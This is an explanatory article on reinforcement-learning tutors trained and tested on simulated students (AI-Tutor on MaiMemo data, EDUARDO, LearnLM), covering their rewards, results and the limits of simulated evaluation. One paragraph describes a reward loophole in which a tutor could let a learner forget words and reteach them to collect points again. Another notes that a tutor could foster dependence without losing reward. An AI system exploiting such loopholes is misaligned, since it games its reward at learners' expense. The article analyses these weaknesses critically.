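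Its reward for each word has one part for what the learner gains now and another for how much longer she will remember it:

reward = (1 − p) + β(new half-life − old half-life)

Here p is the chance that she could already recall the word, the half-life is the same as in Duolingo's half-life regression, and β (beta) sets the weight of the second part. Suppose a word has a half-life of 8 days and she last saw it 8 days ago. Then p is 0.5, so the first part is 0.5. If the review lengthens the half-life to 12 days and β is 0.05, the second part adds 0.2, for a total of 0.7.

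The learner's chance of staying enters when the program weighs present against future rewards:

value of a choice = reward now + (chance she continues × expected value of what follows)

Most reinforcement learning multiplies the value of future rewards by a fixed number such as 0.99 instead of the chance that the learner continues. Suppose future lessons are worth 20 points. A hard word earns 0.9 now and leaves a 90 percent chance that she continues, for a total value of 18.9. An easier word earns only 0.5 but leaves a 97 percent chance, for a total of 19.9. With the fixed 0.99, the hard word would have the higher value, 20.7 to 20.3. Using the chance that she continues gives value to keeping the learner only because she may learn more later, which is a safer aim than rewarding time in the app.

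The memory part has a weakness, because the program earns points when a learner relearns a forgotten word but loses none when she forgets it. If she waits 24 days instead of 8, p falls to 0.125 and the first part of the reward rises from 0.5 to 0.875. In principle, a tutor could teach a word, let the learner forget it, and earn the points again by reteaching it. The second part of the reward discourages this, and the trained tutor seems to review words early. Atkinson's reward from 1972 avoids the problem by counting only what the student still knows at the end.

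Zhai and colleagues trained AI-Tutor on simulated learners built from the logs of MaiMemo, a Chinese vocabulary app. The logs contained more than 23 million study records from 33,700 people. They came from a version of the app that recommended words at random, so the app's scheduling didn't distort them. The researchers used data from half of the learners to build the training simulator, and data from another 40 percent to build a separate simulator for testing the trained tutor.

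In the test, 1,000 simulated learners had 28 days to learn 1,000 words. With AI-Tutor, 31.1 percent stayed for all 28 days, compared with 11.2 percent for the best competing method. The average score on a final test of all the words was 55.9 percent, compared with 22.4 percent. Almost all learners had quit by day 20 with a method that always chose the word they were least likely to know.

The AI-Tutor results include no human learners. The final test was also simulated, with answers drawn at random from the simulator's own estimates of what each learner would recall. The training and test simulators have the same design, so if that design misjudges how people forget or why they quit, both will contain the same mistake. The test came at the end of the 28 days, with no further delay. The comparison with flashcard software is also weak, because Zhai and colleagues took the review rule from the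 scheduler FSRS but replaced its memory model with half-life regression or their own simulator.

TutorRL and EDUARDO, which learn what to say, have so far taught only language models. Some systems that learn which existing activities or problems to assign have been used with real students. Bassen and colleagues tested theirs with online learners, and the GPT-4o trial in Taipei used a handwritten exam to evaluate its algorithm for choosing problems.

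### The student is a proxy too

The basic objection to this kind of training is that a language model is not much like a student. Macina and colleagues partly agree. They did not instruct their simulated student to act confused, so its mistakes are real, but they note that it lacks a person's limited working memory, feelings and childhood misconceptions. A tutor trained on one such student may also learn to correct errors particular to that model.

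A deeper problem is that the simulated student in EDUARDO cannot show whether learning lasts. The student is frozen, so training never changes it. Everything it "learns" is in the text of the conversation, and its own messages remain visible to it during the test, like notes left open in an exam taken right after the lesson. If the researchers removed those messages, its success rate would return to its starting level, however good the tutor had been. A simulated gain of 0.25 therefore does not measure how much a student would remember a month later.

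Some of that gain doesn't come from the tutor. One untrained tutor model had such trouble with its private reasoning that 70 percent of its messages arrived empty, yet its student still gained 0.10. Working on one problem evidently helps with the next, even when the tutor is mostly silent. EDUARDO's reward includes this benefit because it compares the student with its own cold start. A comparison with a student who had worked on the first problem without a tutor would show how much the tutoring added.

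Simulated students are also unusually cooperative. The prompt for EDUARDO's student says that it will face a test and should collaborate with the teacher, who has more experience. Training led EDUARDO's largest model to ask more questions and hold longer conversations, from about seven tutor messages to between nine and ten. Some of the real students in the LearnLM trial lost patience with the tutor's questions, and a thirteen-year-old might quit a conversation that a simulated student would continue.

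A frozen student also cannot become dependent on help. A real student who gets easy answers on Monday may try less hard on Tuesday, but the language model starts each conversation from the same state. A tutor could therefore encourage a bad habit without losing any reward.

AI-Tutor's simulated learners forget and quit, so they cover some of what EDUARDO's student leaves out. But they can't read or misunderstand an explanation. They produce only the probabilities the tutor needs, which come from past learners who had a different tutor.

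Simulated gains may mislead developers who use them to choose tutors. On Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' test, a version of Google's LearnLM raised the simulated student's success rate by only 4.3 points, less than the untrained Qwen model did, which would put it near the bottom of a ranking by simulated gain. They suggest that it withheld too much. Yet in the British trial, teenagers who chatted with LearnLM did at least as well on the next unit as those with human tutors. The comparison is not a direct test, because the versions and problems differed and people checked LearnLM's messages in the trial.

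An earlier study of a fractions tutor had a similar result. Researchers tested a new way of choosing exercises on several different models of students, and it outperformed the usual order in the simulations. Real students did no better with it. The researchers later found that these students differed from those whose data were used to build the models, and had seen the problems in a different order.

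Using many kinds of simulated student and letting them forget between conversations would help, but testing whether simulated gains predict human learning requires giving the same tutors to simulated and real students. EDUARDO's ablation already provides two good candidates. The full version and the version without the two conditions produce almost the same simulated gain but give away solutions at very different rates. If real students remembered more a month later with one than with the other, the simulated gain would have failed to predict that difference.
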